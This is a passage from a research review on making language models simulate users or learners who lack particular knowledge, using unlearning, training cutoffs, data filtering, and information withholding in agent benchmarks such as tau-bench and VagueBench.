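Gradient ascent, the oldest choice for L_f, uses the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, so training makes the correct answer less probable. Nothing in L_f stops training from lowering that probability further once the fact is gone. In Li and colleagues' experiment on Llama2-7B, gradient ascent left the model unable to answer any of the questions, including ones about facts it should have kept. A newer variant, negative preference optimisation, reduces each answer's effect on the update as that answer becomes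 less probable.

Even with a retention term, the damage tends to spread to neighbouring facts. In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that should forget where J.K. Rowling lives, which is private, but still know her most famous book. They tested several methods on models that had to forget the addresses, parents and email addresses of invented authors but retain their names, genres and awards. Gradient ascent removed both kinds of fact. They got a better balance by updating only the parts of the model that mattered for the private facts and not for the public ones, but this removed less of the private information.

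A forgetting term that only makes the right answer unlikely also does not determine what the model says instead. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, applied three common unlearning methods to facts about invented authors and describe models that made up a replacement for the forgotten fact instead of refusing to answer. A made-up answer might suit a simulated user with a false belief, but the builder cannot control which false belief it is.

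Another kind of forgetting term does specify the replacement. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) explains it with a man named Wilhelm Wattenbach, whose life the model should forget:

1. Take a text such as "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in" and replace the name with that of a little-known or generic person, giving "Paul Marston was born in".
2. Record the probabilities that the original model assigns to the next token. This is the teacher distribution.
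3. Train a copy of the model, the student, to produce those probabilities when the text contains the name Wattenbach.

The teacher distribution contains the sort of guess the model makes about someone it has never heard of, and nothing about Wattenbach's real birthplace. The substitute name is in effect a twin, like the invented products in the survey experiment, but it supplies the training target rather than just a baseline for comparison. Of the methods in this section, this one comes closest to what fidelity requires, because it aims at a whole distribution of ignorant replies. How close it gets depends on how much the model's replies about Paul Marston resemble those M₋f would give about Wattenbach.

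### A student who has unlearned Python

Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, apply unlearning to a simulated learner. Students often learn a subject better by teaching it, and a language model could play the pupil they teach. Models prompted to act as pupils tend to drift back to expert explanations, so Song and colleagues tried to reduce the model's knowledge.

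They collected 2,074 multiple-choice questions about the programming language Python, some from websites and some from ChatGPT-5.1, covering 22 concepts such as functions, operators and lists. The 16 concepts with the most questions were the ones to forget. The researchers divided the questions as follows:

| Set | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | 903 | About half the questions on the 16 concepts |
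| Retain | 441 | All 251 questions on the other six concepts, and 190 on the 16 |
| Test | 730 | The remaining questions on the 16 concepts |

Song and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model. For the forgetting term, they built a teacher distribution by replacing each correct answer with three plausible wrong ones, then trained the model to match it using the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The retention term had a weight of 1. They trained only a small set of added parameters, which takes much less compute than updating the whole model.

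They varied the amount of unlearning by using between 10% and 50% of the questions on the 16 concepts, where 50% is the full forget set. The original model answered about 85% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy fell to about 75% at the 10% level and below 50% at the 40% level and above. The results are averages over five runs with different random seeds. None of the test questions were in the forget set, so the model had not just learned to get particular questions wrong.

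Next, the researchers tried to teach the student again, in two ways. The simpler one was to train it on the correct answers to the questions it had unlearned. The other used a coach:

1. The student answers a question and explains its choice.
2. A judge model assesses both the answer and the explanation.
3. If either is wrong, a coach, played by DeepSeek-V3.2, explains the mistake.
4. The researchers train the student on the conversation, and it tries the same question again.

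Both methods raised accuracy at every level of unlearning, but neither brought it back to 85%, and students that had unlearned more fell further short. On questions about exception handling (how a program deals with errors), the student with 10% unlearning began to improve within the first rounds of coaching. The students with 30% and 50% unlearning stayed at low accuracy for a long time, with an occasional correct answer.

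In one conversation, the student had to choose why a programmer would write "raise NewError('msg') from original_error". It first chose the answer that the command hides the original error and makes the system more secure, explaining that hidden messages keep information from attackers. After the coaching, it chose the answer that the command links the two errors, explaining that this helps with debugging.

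### Are wrong answers the same as being a novice?

The experiment shows that unlearning can make a model worse at Python questions by an adjustable amount, but there is little evidence that the resulting model is a believable beginner.

Song and colleagues report accuracy only for the 16 concepts that the student should forget. Without results for the six it should keep, we can't tell whether the student lost only the intended concepts, became worse at Python in general, or became worse at multiple-choice questions on any subject. Permitted use matters here as much as it did for facts in the prompt, since a pupil who has not yet learned about exceptions may know lists well.

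The training target makes this more of a worry. A learner who lacks a concept would guess, and would be right a quarter of the time if every question had four options, like the one about errors. A teacher distribution made of wrong answers doesn't represent that learner. A model trained on it may learn to avoid the option it recognises as correct, which requires knowing the answer. Accuracy just below 50% fits a mixture of remaining knowledge, guessing and avoidance, but doesn't reveal the proportions. One could look for avoidance by testing whether accuracy ever falls clearly below chance, or whether the model also picks wrong options on subjects it never unlearned.

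Beginners also make the same mistake repeatedly. Someone who thinks that "from" hides an error will carry that idea into the next program, and Yuan and colleagues require the same consistency from a simulated pupil. Spreading the target over three wrong answers gives the model no reason to settle on one misconception. In the example about errors, the wrong option already mentioned hiding the original error and improving security, so the student's explanation mostly elaborates on that text and may be weak evidence of a belief it would hold elsewhere. Open questions, or a request to write a short program, would better test whether the misconception exists outside the list of options.

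A further problem is that DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrites the student's replies to improve their grammar and tone. It is instructed to preserve their meaning, but it is proficient in Python and could replace a vague phrase with the correct term or repair a confused sentence. The replies would then contain knowledge that unlearning had removed from the student. The rewriting also makes a beginner's replies fluent. Comparing the original and rewritten replies would show how much this matters.

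According to the abstract, unlearning produces more novice-like replies than prompting a model to act like a beginner, but the reported experiments compare the student only with the original model. Unlearning may well be better, though these experiments don't yet show that. The paper lists a comparison with prompting and studies with people as future work.

### Testing for residual knowledge

A model can stop giving an answer and still hold the knowledge behind it. Xu and colleagues therefore distinguish behavioural suppression, which blocks an output, from unlearning, which is supposed to remove the fact's influence. Three kinds of test help distinguish the two.

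The easiest way to recover the correct answer is to reword the question. In Li and colleagues' experiment, rewording raised the recovered share of the correct answer from 0.28 to 0.46 for WISE and from 0.08 to 0.14 for AlphaEdit. Those increases are large enough to matter in a simulation, because an assistant will naturally rephrase a question that the customer doesn't seem to understand.

Indirect questions ask for something that follows from the forgotten fact, or are hard to answer without it, as with Cohen and colleagues' question about the founder of Paisley Park Records. Xu and colleagues point out that a model may also work out a removed fact from related facts it has kept. This isn't always a failure in a simulated user, since a customer who doesn't know the term "access point name" may reasonably infer that her phone has some setting for reaching the network. The test has to separate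 what she could infer from what only a technician would infer.

A third test measures how quickly the model relearns the knowledge. If a little further training restores a whole subject, the model had probably kept most of it. The test needs a control model that never learned the subject and gets the same training. Without that control, fast relearning could just mean that the subject is easy, or that the model has picked up the format of the questions again.

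Song and colleagues interpret the student's recovery in their relearning results as learning from a coach, but researchers who study unlearning would treat it as a possible sign that the knowledge was never removed. Both could be true. Song and colleagues hope to use the student's progress to assess the people who teach. But if an explanation mainly reactivates hidden knowledge, a weak one might work as well as a good one, and the student's progress would be a poor measure of the explanation's quality. One could test this by giving the student explanations that mention the right topic but leave out the key idea, since a real beginner should gain little from them.

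Results from stronger tests are discouraging. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (To and Le, 2025) found that models which seemed to have forgotten the Harry Potter books often still had knowledge of them, and that larger models had more. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) found that edited and unlearned facts often remained recoverable, and that more robust removal disturbed neighbouring facts. Tests can also wrongly indicate that a model has knowledge it never had. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend running the same test on material that the model certainly never learned.

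Much of this research is about privacy and security, where a single successful recovery by an attacker counts as a failure. A user simulator has an easier task because nobody is trying to trick the simulated customer into revealing what an access point name is, so knowledge that surfaces only under deliberate attack may do no harm. The greater risk is a small, steady influence on ordinary replies, like the shift of a few tenths of a point in the product ratings. Tests that look for the forgotten answer in the output would miss this influence, but a twin comparison, with an invented setting in place of the access point name, could detect it.

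### Facts that return through memory or search

Some simulated users keep notes on earlier conversations or can look things up, as a real customer would. Either ability can bring back a fact that a builder has removed from the weights.

Lin and colleagues examined these routes in a controlled setting. Their models had learned 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then had to forget ten of the authors (200 questions). The researchers applied three unlearning methods to two base models, giving six unlearned models. They then added a memory, a search tool over a fixed collection of web pages, or both. They scored each answer by its word overlap with the correct one, where 100 is a perfect match.

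Adding memory raised scores on the forgotten authors in five of the six models. The largest increase without search was in Qwen3-8B, from 16.8 to 30.1. With both memory and search, its score reached 36.9. Of the three Qwen models, it had forgotten the most when tested alone but revealed the most when it had memory and search. A test of the weights alone is therefore a poor guide to how a complete simulator will behave.

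It is less clear that the memory restored the facts. According to a figure caption in the paper, neither the memory nor the web pages contained any record of the forgotten authors, but the main text describes a collection that covers all 200. If the caption is right, the higher scores must have another cause. For instance, the memory may have shown the models how answers in this test usually look, which would raise word overlap even when the facts were wrong.

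The search results are also inconclusive. Search alone lowered the average score on the forgotten authors from 29.7 to 12.9, but it also lowered the average on the authors the models were supposed to remember from 34.9 to 17.3. The models had become worse at answering in general, and some of the Qwen models often returned nothing.

Xu and colleagues describe a more direct test of memory, in which researchers planted made-up strings in long conversation histories, deleted the original records, and checked whether an assistant could still reproduce the strings. In the worst case, about a fifth still leaked because the system had also stored summaries of the conversations. Rewriting the summaries halved the leak, and deleting the strings from both the records and the summaries stopped it. Xu and colleagues also review a medical assistant that no longer retrieved any of the deleted items from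 its memory but still answered 73% of the questions about them correctly, presumably from its weights.

The builder of a simulated customer would need to treat memory and search results as parts of the prompt and filter them the way Zhang's character view filters a scene. A note in which a technician explains access point names belongs in the customer's memory if it comes from her own earlier call, but not if it comes from another customer's call or from a case summary written for the company's staff. Search needs a different rule, because a real customer can look up an access point name too. But she can't search for a term she has never heard, so her first query should be something like "phone internet not working", and the simulator should learn about the setting only if it appears in the results.

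## Training on data that leave the knowledge out

A model cannot recall a fact that its training data neither contained nor implied, so it needs no instruction to ignore the fact, and rewording a question cannot elicit it. The model may still infer things that no training document states. For example, a model trained only on text from before 1914 might predict a war in Europe, as a well-read person of the time could have.

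Model builders can exclude from the training data everything written after a certain date, or everything about a certain subject. Excluding text by date produces a historical language model, which scholars want for simulating the readers and writers of a past period.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and pretraining compared

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, compared pretraining on old books with two cheaper methods. In their first experiment, each model had to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914:

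- GPT-4o received the publication date and either one or 20 sample passages in its prompt.
- GPT-4o-mini had some extra training, known as fine-tuning, on about 2,000 passages from the period and their continuations.
- GPT-1914, a small model with 774 million parameters, had trained from scratch on books published between 1880 and 1914 and on nothing else.

A classifier then estimated a date for each continuation. The researchers compared these dates with the classifier's estimates for the real passages, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.310 for GPT-4o with one sample passage and 0.350 with 20, so more examples didn't help. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914 and 0.002 for the fine-tuned model.

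By this measure, fine-tuning worked at least as well as pretraining. But the classifier had learned only to date text, probably from coarse features of style. An answer written in the style of 1910 could easily pass as text from that time even if it contained a fact from 1950.

The researchers therefore also tested human readers, using 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One explained beriberi, which doctors at the time often thought was a fungal disease. Another, from 1913, described an imagined sunrise on the moon in rich colours, because nobody had yet seen a photograph of an airless world. The researchers wrote a question for each passage to answer, then they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on roughly 200 of these question-and-passage pairs at a time, for a total of $29.50.

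Three experts first judged whether answers were plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 48% of answers from the ordinary GPT-4o-mini, 64% from GPT-4o and 80% from the fine-tuned model. They found the task hard and often had to look things up. Up to 20% of the prompted answers, depending on the model, contained a disclaimer, such as a remark that something was "not yet known" in 1914, which reveals the later fact. The ratings did not penalise these disclaimers, so the figures for the prompted models are probably too high.

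In a second test, new experts saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a period source. They picked the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, GPT-4o's 10% and GPT-4o-mini's 4%. If the experts had been unable to tell the fine-tuned answers from the real ones, they would have picked both about equally often. The test doesn't show whether they noticed modern knowledge or something else about the writing.

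Neither test with human readers included GPT-1914. Readers might well have spotted its answers for a different reason, because its prose is often incoherent. According to one continuation, a photographic exposure "must not exceed one second at least". The case for pretraining is therefore based on how GPT-1914 was made, not on how convincing its answers are. Fine-tuning can add a period's style or a learner's typical mistakes, but the later knowledge stays in the weights.

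### Three larger historical models

Later projects have trained larger models on more text. They include TimeCapsule (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026, *TIMECAPSULE*), TypewriterLM (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*) and Talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*).

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Conversation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 136,302 documents from 1800–1875, mostly British | None described; it continues a text |
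| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens from 1700–1913, 98% of them from books in Harvard's library | Answers limited to the words of old texts |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens from before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court cases | Old reference books, then supervision by a modern model |

Grigorian and Yaghoobian chose 1875 as the cutoff because the telephone, practical electric light and the petrol car followed soon after. They report that no later year appears in the training text. This check can only catch leaks that include a date. Luo and colleagues report that a version of the model still produces "Digitized by Google", a phrase that scanning left in the old books.

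Grigorian and Yaghoobian also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On Victorian prose, TimeCapsule scored 37.6 and GPT-2, an early general-purpose model, scored 68.8. But Mistral-7B, a larger modern model, scored 16.5. Perplexity therefore measures how well a model handles the language of the period, and a model can do that very well even if it contains knowledge of later events.

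When the researchers asked about things from after 1875, TimeCapsule connected "computer" with a lung that is "enlarged and hypertrophied" and "internet" with the sea. Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret the first answer as plausible Victorian reasoning that leads from computing to medical statistics and then to lung disease. This interpretation seems generous, because in 1875 a computer was a person who did calculations, and a weak model may produce equally odd answers about any rare word. One could check by also asking about invented words and counting how often the answers turn to medicine.

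Expert readers are not a reliable check either. Two scholars of English judged 20 paragraphs, half of which were real. One recognised all ten generated paragraphs and the other recognised six, but each mistook four or five of the ten real ones for generated text. One rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought "brick-and-mortar" was an expression from the 1990s.

TypewriterLM and Talkie also had to learn to answer questions. Developers usually teach this with example conversations written by people today or by modern models, which would bring later knowledge back in. Luo and colleagues limited the vocabulary of the answers instead. If p is a passage from an old text, V(p) the set of words in it and A a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this", they accepted an answer only if each of its words was in

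V(p) ∪ A,

apart from small corrections for word endings and scanning errors. Numbers also had to come from the passage.

They built two training sets this way. In the smaller one, of about 1,000 examples, Claude Opus wrote the questions and people checked them for later knowledge. For the larger one, of 287,860 examples, they first trained TypewriterLM itself to write a question for a given answer. A modern model still judged the quality of the examples in both sets. The rule excludes words like "television" but not modern ideas expressed in old words.

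Levine and colleagues first made questions and answers from old books that have a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. They then had Talkie respond to a wide range of requests and trained it to prefer the responses that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated higher. This raised its average rating for following instructions from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

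### The surprisal test

If a cutoff has worked, the model should find descriptions of later events harder to predict than descriptions of earlier ones. Surprisal measures this. The surprisal of a text is −log₂ P, where P is the probability the model gives it, so an unlikely text has a high surprisal. Longer texts are always less probable, so researchers divide by length:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) / number of bytes in the text.

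One byte is about one letter of English. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for the years 1700 to 2025 and put each into the same sentence, which asks what the model thinks about the event and states the year. They scored only the description and the year. These are the averages for events before and after each model's cutoff, before any conversation training in the case of TypewriterLM and Talkie:

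| Model | Cutoff | Events before | Events after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | 1875 | 1.650 | 1.960 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| Talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |

For a description of 100 letters, the difference for TypewriterLM is about 37 bits, which makes the later description roughly a hundred billion times less probable. For the control, a modern model called Llama-3.1-8B, surprisal stayed flat across the decades and fell slightly for recent ones, so later events are not harder to predict for a model that has read about them.

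Levine and colleagues found a similar pattern with nearly 5,000 event descriptions from the *New York Times*. Talkie's surprisal rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

The test shows that a cutoff has had a large effect, but it can't show that nothing leaked. An average over hundreds of events barely changes if five of them leaked into the training data. Some of the rise in surprisal comes from vocabulary, since a description of a moon landing contains words that are rare in the training data of a model with a 1913 cutoff. Adding twins, here invented events described in similar words, would make the test more sensitive, because lower surprisal for the real events would suggest a leak.

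Luo and colleagues also tested recall directly, with 1,744 questions about what an event was and when it happened. Under their strict rule, an answer counts only if it gives the right year and some correct detail that was not in the question. The version of TypewriterLM trained on the larger set of examples met this rule for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of events after it (one of 1,168). The conversational version of Talkie scored 34.5% before its cutoff and 0% after, and TimeCapsule scored zero for both periods.

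TimeCapsule's leak rate of zero is not evidence of a clean cutoff, because the model also can't recall events it did read about. Talkie's result is stronger evidence, but it still understates the leakage. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie names Franklin D. Roosevelt and lists laws from his New Deal. In an earlier run of the recall test, it also dated the New Deal to 1933. A single question about each event can therefore miss knowledge that appears when the question is repeated or reworded.

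### How later knowledge gets in

Some texts carry the wrong date. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The library catalogue gives that year for later volumes too, so they passed the filter. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into an earlier version of the model, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which started in 1789.

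A correctly dated book can contain later material, such as a modern introduction, an editor's footnotes or a library's stamps. Luo and colleagues used rules to remove much of this material. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to find documents with anachronistic phrases, but Talkie still has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Older text recognition software makes many mistakes when it turns scanned pages into text. With the same amount of computing, models trained on its output reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Modern recognition systems are more accurate, but they are built on language models, and Levine and colleagues found that they sometimes insert modern facts. The team is now developing its own recognition system for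 old texts.

Conversation training can give a model modern habits even when it adds no facts. After training with Claude as the judge, an earlier and smaller version of Talkie answered in lists, like a chatbot. This is a particular problem for simulated users, because the judge rewards a model for following instructions helpfully, as an assistant should, and a confused customer often doesn't do that.

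### Talking to a model from 1930

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie to study people's beliefs about the past. People tend to think morals have declined. The researchers randomly assigned 240 participants to either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Participants talked with their model and predicted how it would complete sentences about moral questions, such as one about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household.

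Before and after the session, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good, today and 100 years ago. The rating for 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. The ratings for today hardly changed, so Talkie's answers seem to have lowered participants' opinion of the past.

The experiment doesn't show that Talkie's ignorance of later events caused the change. The two models also differ in size, style and ability, and participants knew which kind of model they had. Yakura and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to all these factors together. They suggest that a better comparison would be another model trained by Levine and colleagues, which has the same design as Talkie but learned from modern web text.

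Yakura and colleagues also require that the cutoff hold across the whole system, including its prompts, search tools and safety filters, and they do not accept the model's own account as evidence that it does. Their paper is unclear about whether participants used an instruction-tuned version of Talkie. One appendix says they did, while another says the historical model has no instruction tuning. Only the tuned version had Claude's supervision.

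The researchers could make only a rough comparison with real people, using old opinion polls that covered eight of the sentences. Talkie's answers matched the majority's on five, while coin tosses would match four on average. The polls also date from after Talkie's cutoff, because nobody had asked a national sample these questions by 1930. A model trained on what people published in 1930 also mostly reflects those who could write and get into print.

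### Leaving out one subject

A historical model would simulate a phone customer poorly, because its training text leaves out mobile phones altogether, not just the term "access point name". Filtering by subject would suit this case better, because it removes the text about one subject and keeps the rest, including recent text.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They wanted models that anyone could download and modify without recovering this knowledge. Their filter has two stages:

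1. A program searches every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen". It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, which is more than 90% of them.
2. A small classifier reads the others and decides which to remove.

The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document that the first filtering stage flags. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. The researchers then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered text, using 550 billion tokens for each.

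The filtered models did no better than chance on the missing subject when the test scored each possible answer separately. On multiple-choice questions, filtering lowered scores less than the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training did, perhaps partly because the options give clues. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain. They found that filtering did not lower scores on tests of other knowledge.

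The gap also held up well under further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, and the filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models treated with the suppression methods. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on the subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a suppression method that scrambles a model's internal processing of an unwanted subject. This resistance matters when a builder fine-tunes a simulator to write like a customer, because the fine-tuning could otherwise bring back knowledge the customer isn't supposed to have.

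A simulated user should still be able to learn when someone explains things to her. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could do this, using 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. This is a security weakness, but a simulated customer or pupil needs this ability. Models treated with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. A customer simulated by such a model might never understand even a good explanation from the assistant.

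The test was easy, though. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the summary at hand, so a model only had to find the answer in a short text. Real learners misread and forget explanations, while a filtered model may learn from one sentence what a real customer would need to hear several times.

A new skill is harder to learn from a prompt. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on text from before 1931 a few sample Python programs and asked them to write new ones. All the correct solutions were single lines or small changes to a sample. For example, after seeing a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus to a minus. Larger models did slightly better, but all did far worse than models trained on the web.

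Training a filtered model to hold a false belief in place of the missing knowledge has proved difficult. O'Brien and colleagues had a modern model rewrite biology papers with mistakes in them and added these to the final stage of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the real subject. The false papers may have taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess better. The researchers also suspect that the papers didn't give a consistent false account because they were rewritten one at a time.

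Removing whole documents also removes whatever else they contain. A travel blog might explain access point names in one sentence and cover trains in the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead tried to remove medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, but harmed other abilities less. It also worked better in larger models. With the filter, the largest model needed about 7,000 times as much compute to reach a given level of medical ability.

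The unfiltered and filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues have the same design and amount of training, so a researcher could use them as M and M₋f, a pair that most tests of simulated ignorance lack. The filtered model could also be the control in relearning tests of unlearned models. The main obstacle is that neither model has been trained to hold a conversation.

### The price of a gap

A cutoff date is a crude way to choose what a simulated person doesn't know, because it removes everything that came later, including ordinary knowledge that anyone alive today has. Recent cutoffs remove less of that knowledge. Luo and colleagues mention families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. These could simulate someone who hasn't heard of a recent event, but not someone who has never heard of a setting that phones have had for decades.

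For distant dates, there is also little text to learn from. TypewriterLM's training made more than two and a half passes over its 54 billion tokens. On a test of common sense about everyday situations, TypewriterLM chose the right continuation 36% of the time and Talkie 50%, compared with 66% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Part of this gap comes from the test's modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in older prose, TypewriterLM rose to 40% and Qwen3-4B fell to 54%. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far less capable than those that builders use as simulators today.

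Subject filtering avoids both problems but needs a new training run for each gap in knowledge. Even GPT-1914, which is tiny by current standards, took $1,440 of computing to train, almost 50 times the cost of fine-tuning on 200 passages. The filtering itself took O'Brien and colleagues less than 1% of the computing that training did, but it still ran for a day and a half on 80 specialised processors.

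A test with 50 simulated customers, each ignorant of different things, would in principle need 50 models. It would cost less to train one model without any of the subjects at issue and put what each customer does know about them into her prompt. O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar design for security, in which a filtered model can look up sensitive material only when serving trusted users. For the phone customer, adding knowledge through the prompt could work well if she knows a handful of facts about her settings. It would work less well for a customer who has spent years fixing phones, because the Python experiment suggests that a model gets only a small part of a skill from its prompt.

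## Withheld information in agent benchmarks and debate experiments

Most people who test AI assistants simulate the user with an existing model and control what its prompt contains, rather than editing or training a model for the role. Much of the work of designing a test is therefore deciding who receives which fact.

In τ-bench, the simulated customer receives private instructions that describe her persona and goal and state what she knows and what she doesn't. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) calls these instructions a blueprint. Only the agent being tested can look up orders, bookings and account details in the company's database, and only the scoring program has the database's correct final state.

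*VitaBench 2.0* also has a record of each user's past conversations and purchases, which goes to the agent. In one task, a user who has a meeting on the 26th asks for a coffee to stay alert. The facts that determine the right order are in four places:

| Fact | Who has it |
|---|---|
| She takes high-caffeine coffee in the morning and low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon | The agent, in the record of past conversations |
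| The meeting is in the afternoon | The simulated user |
| Which shops sell which drinks | The database, which the agent can search |
| The order should be a low-caffeine coffee, delivered to her workplace | The evaluator |

To succeed, the agent has to find her caffeine habit in the record, notice that it depends on the time of day, and ask when the meeting is.

### Ignorance and reticence

A simulated user must be ignorant, in the sense used so far, of the solution and the contents of the database. She knows her own wishes and circumstances but should be reticent about them, revealing them only when the agent asks. People often call failures of both kinds leaks, although they are different problems. The phone customer does not know that her account is suspended. She does know her phone number and the day her mobile data stopped working, but a test of whether the agent collects these details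 works only if she waits to be asked.

Leaving the suspension out of the simulated user's prompt works, but her phone number has to be there because she must give it when the agent asks. The prompt for a reticent simulator therefore usually includes the fact and a rule about when to reveal it. Many models broke such rules in Zhang's scenes.

Reticence is also a less strict requirement than ignorance. The customer's wishes may influence her replies from the start, for instance when she turns down a restaurant because it costs too much, as long as she doesn't announce her budget unprompted. A fact she doesn't know should not influence her replies at all.

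Early tests of conversational recommenders, programs that suggest films or other items in a dialogue, simulated a user who didn't know the answer by using a model that knew it and was told to withhold it. Each test picks a film that a real user liked and counts a success if the recommender suggests it. Someone looking for a film can describe her tastes but doesn't yet know the title. iEvaLM, an evaluation method from 2023, put the title in the simulated user's prompt and told the model not to say it. Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, found that the target leaked through both the simulator's replies and the conversation history that the recommender received, which inflated the scores. Their own simulator's prompt described the target by attributes such as its genre and left out the title until the recommender had found it.

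### A user who doesn't know her own tastes

*VitaBench 2.0* withholds the user's preferences from the simulator, so the simulator does not have to pretend not to know them. It works from a to-do list, and its prompt tells it to give vague answers such as "whatever" or "you decide" if the agent asks about the user's preferences. Where a task requires the agent to ask something, as in the coffee example, the simulator can give an answer that the test's designers wrote in advance.

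The restriction also affects how she reacts to suggestions. Suppose she asks for a fruit tea and the record shows that she always takes half sugar. If the agent suggests one with full sugar, the simulator accepts it, though a real customer would object, because its instructions are to check only the conditions stated in the request. The evaluator ignores this acceptance and marks the order as wrong, so scores stay meaningful. However, the test gives an agent no credit for the sensible step of asking how sweet she likes her tea, and may even teach it that such questions are pointless.

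The restriction may also matter less for the scores than its designers suggest. In a separate experiment, they gave the agents the correct preferences for each task. Scores improved, but DeepSeek models still averaged only 52.7 out of 100 and Claude models 51.2. A simulator that revealed its preferences unprompted would probably not help agents much more than this did, though a hint at the right moment might be easier to use than a list.

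### Splitting the profile from the log

In Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *KnowU-Bench*, agents operate an emulated Android phone, and the simulated user does know her own preferences. The test divides the evidence about her in two:

- Her profile, which contains her preferences, habits and constraints, goes only to the simulator.
- A log of what she has done on the phone, with times and places, goes only to the agent.

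Given a request such as "order lunch for me today", the agent can look for patterns in the log or ask the user. She can answer questions about her tastes, which the user in *VitaBench 2.0* cannot. The simulator also receives the current state of the phone and its surroundings. This is less of a problem than giving the τ-bench customer the company's database, since people can see their own phones. But a real user would not normally follow every screen while an assistant works, so the simulator may have more information about the agent's progress than she would.

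A split of this kind makes her reticence more important. Chen and colleagues measure the efficiency of an agent's questions by averaging

S / max(c, 1),

where S is the agent's score on a task, between 0 and 1, and c is the number of questions it asked. An agent that asks one general question and gets the whole profile in reply would do better on this measure than one that reaches the same score with four precise questions. The measure thus depends on how talkative the simulator is. In practice agents asked little. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most successful, asked 0.4 questions per personalised task on average, and two thirds of its failures on these tasks came from not clarifying enough.

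Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, criticise both benchmarks for not marking which missing details the agent could infer from the user's history and which only the user can supply. Their own test labels every detail. If the user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", her past bookings identify the restaurant, but the agent has to ask about the time and party size. For details the agent has to ask about, they tried to pick answers that differ from the app's defaults, so that an agent would rarely succeed by leaving the form unchanged.

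Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven agents tested, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in 47.7% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user could supply. These results depend on a simulator that answers only what the agent asks. If the simulator volunteered the party size along with the time, an agent would get a booking right without noticing that anything was missing.

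### Release rules, step by step

*VagueBench*, from *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026), has the most explicit rules for withholding information. The researchers took complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed parts of them. In one example, the user wants a few recommendations for Japanese restaurants near University Avenue in Palo Alto, for a business dinner at about $120 per person, ideally with a private room, but the agent sees only "Palo Alto Japanese food".

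The simulator's prompt contains the complete request and a table of the missing pieces. Each piece has keywords that indicate what sort of question should release it, and a reply to use. When the agent asks a question, the simulator follows five rules:

1. If the question matches a missing piece in meaning, the simulator reveals that piece. "Roughly how much do you want to spend?" releases the budget, although the keywords are "budget", "price" and "spending".
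2. If the question matches nothing, the simulator picks a deflection such as "I haven't decided yet" or "you decide for me".
3. It volunteers nothing else. "Any requirements for your meal?" releases only the business occasion, because that is the only piece it matches precisely.
4. It releases each piece once. If the agent asks again, the simulator repeats the answer or points out that it has already given it, and the agent gets no further credit.
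5. If one question matches several pieces, it releases them all in one reply.

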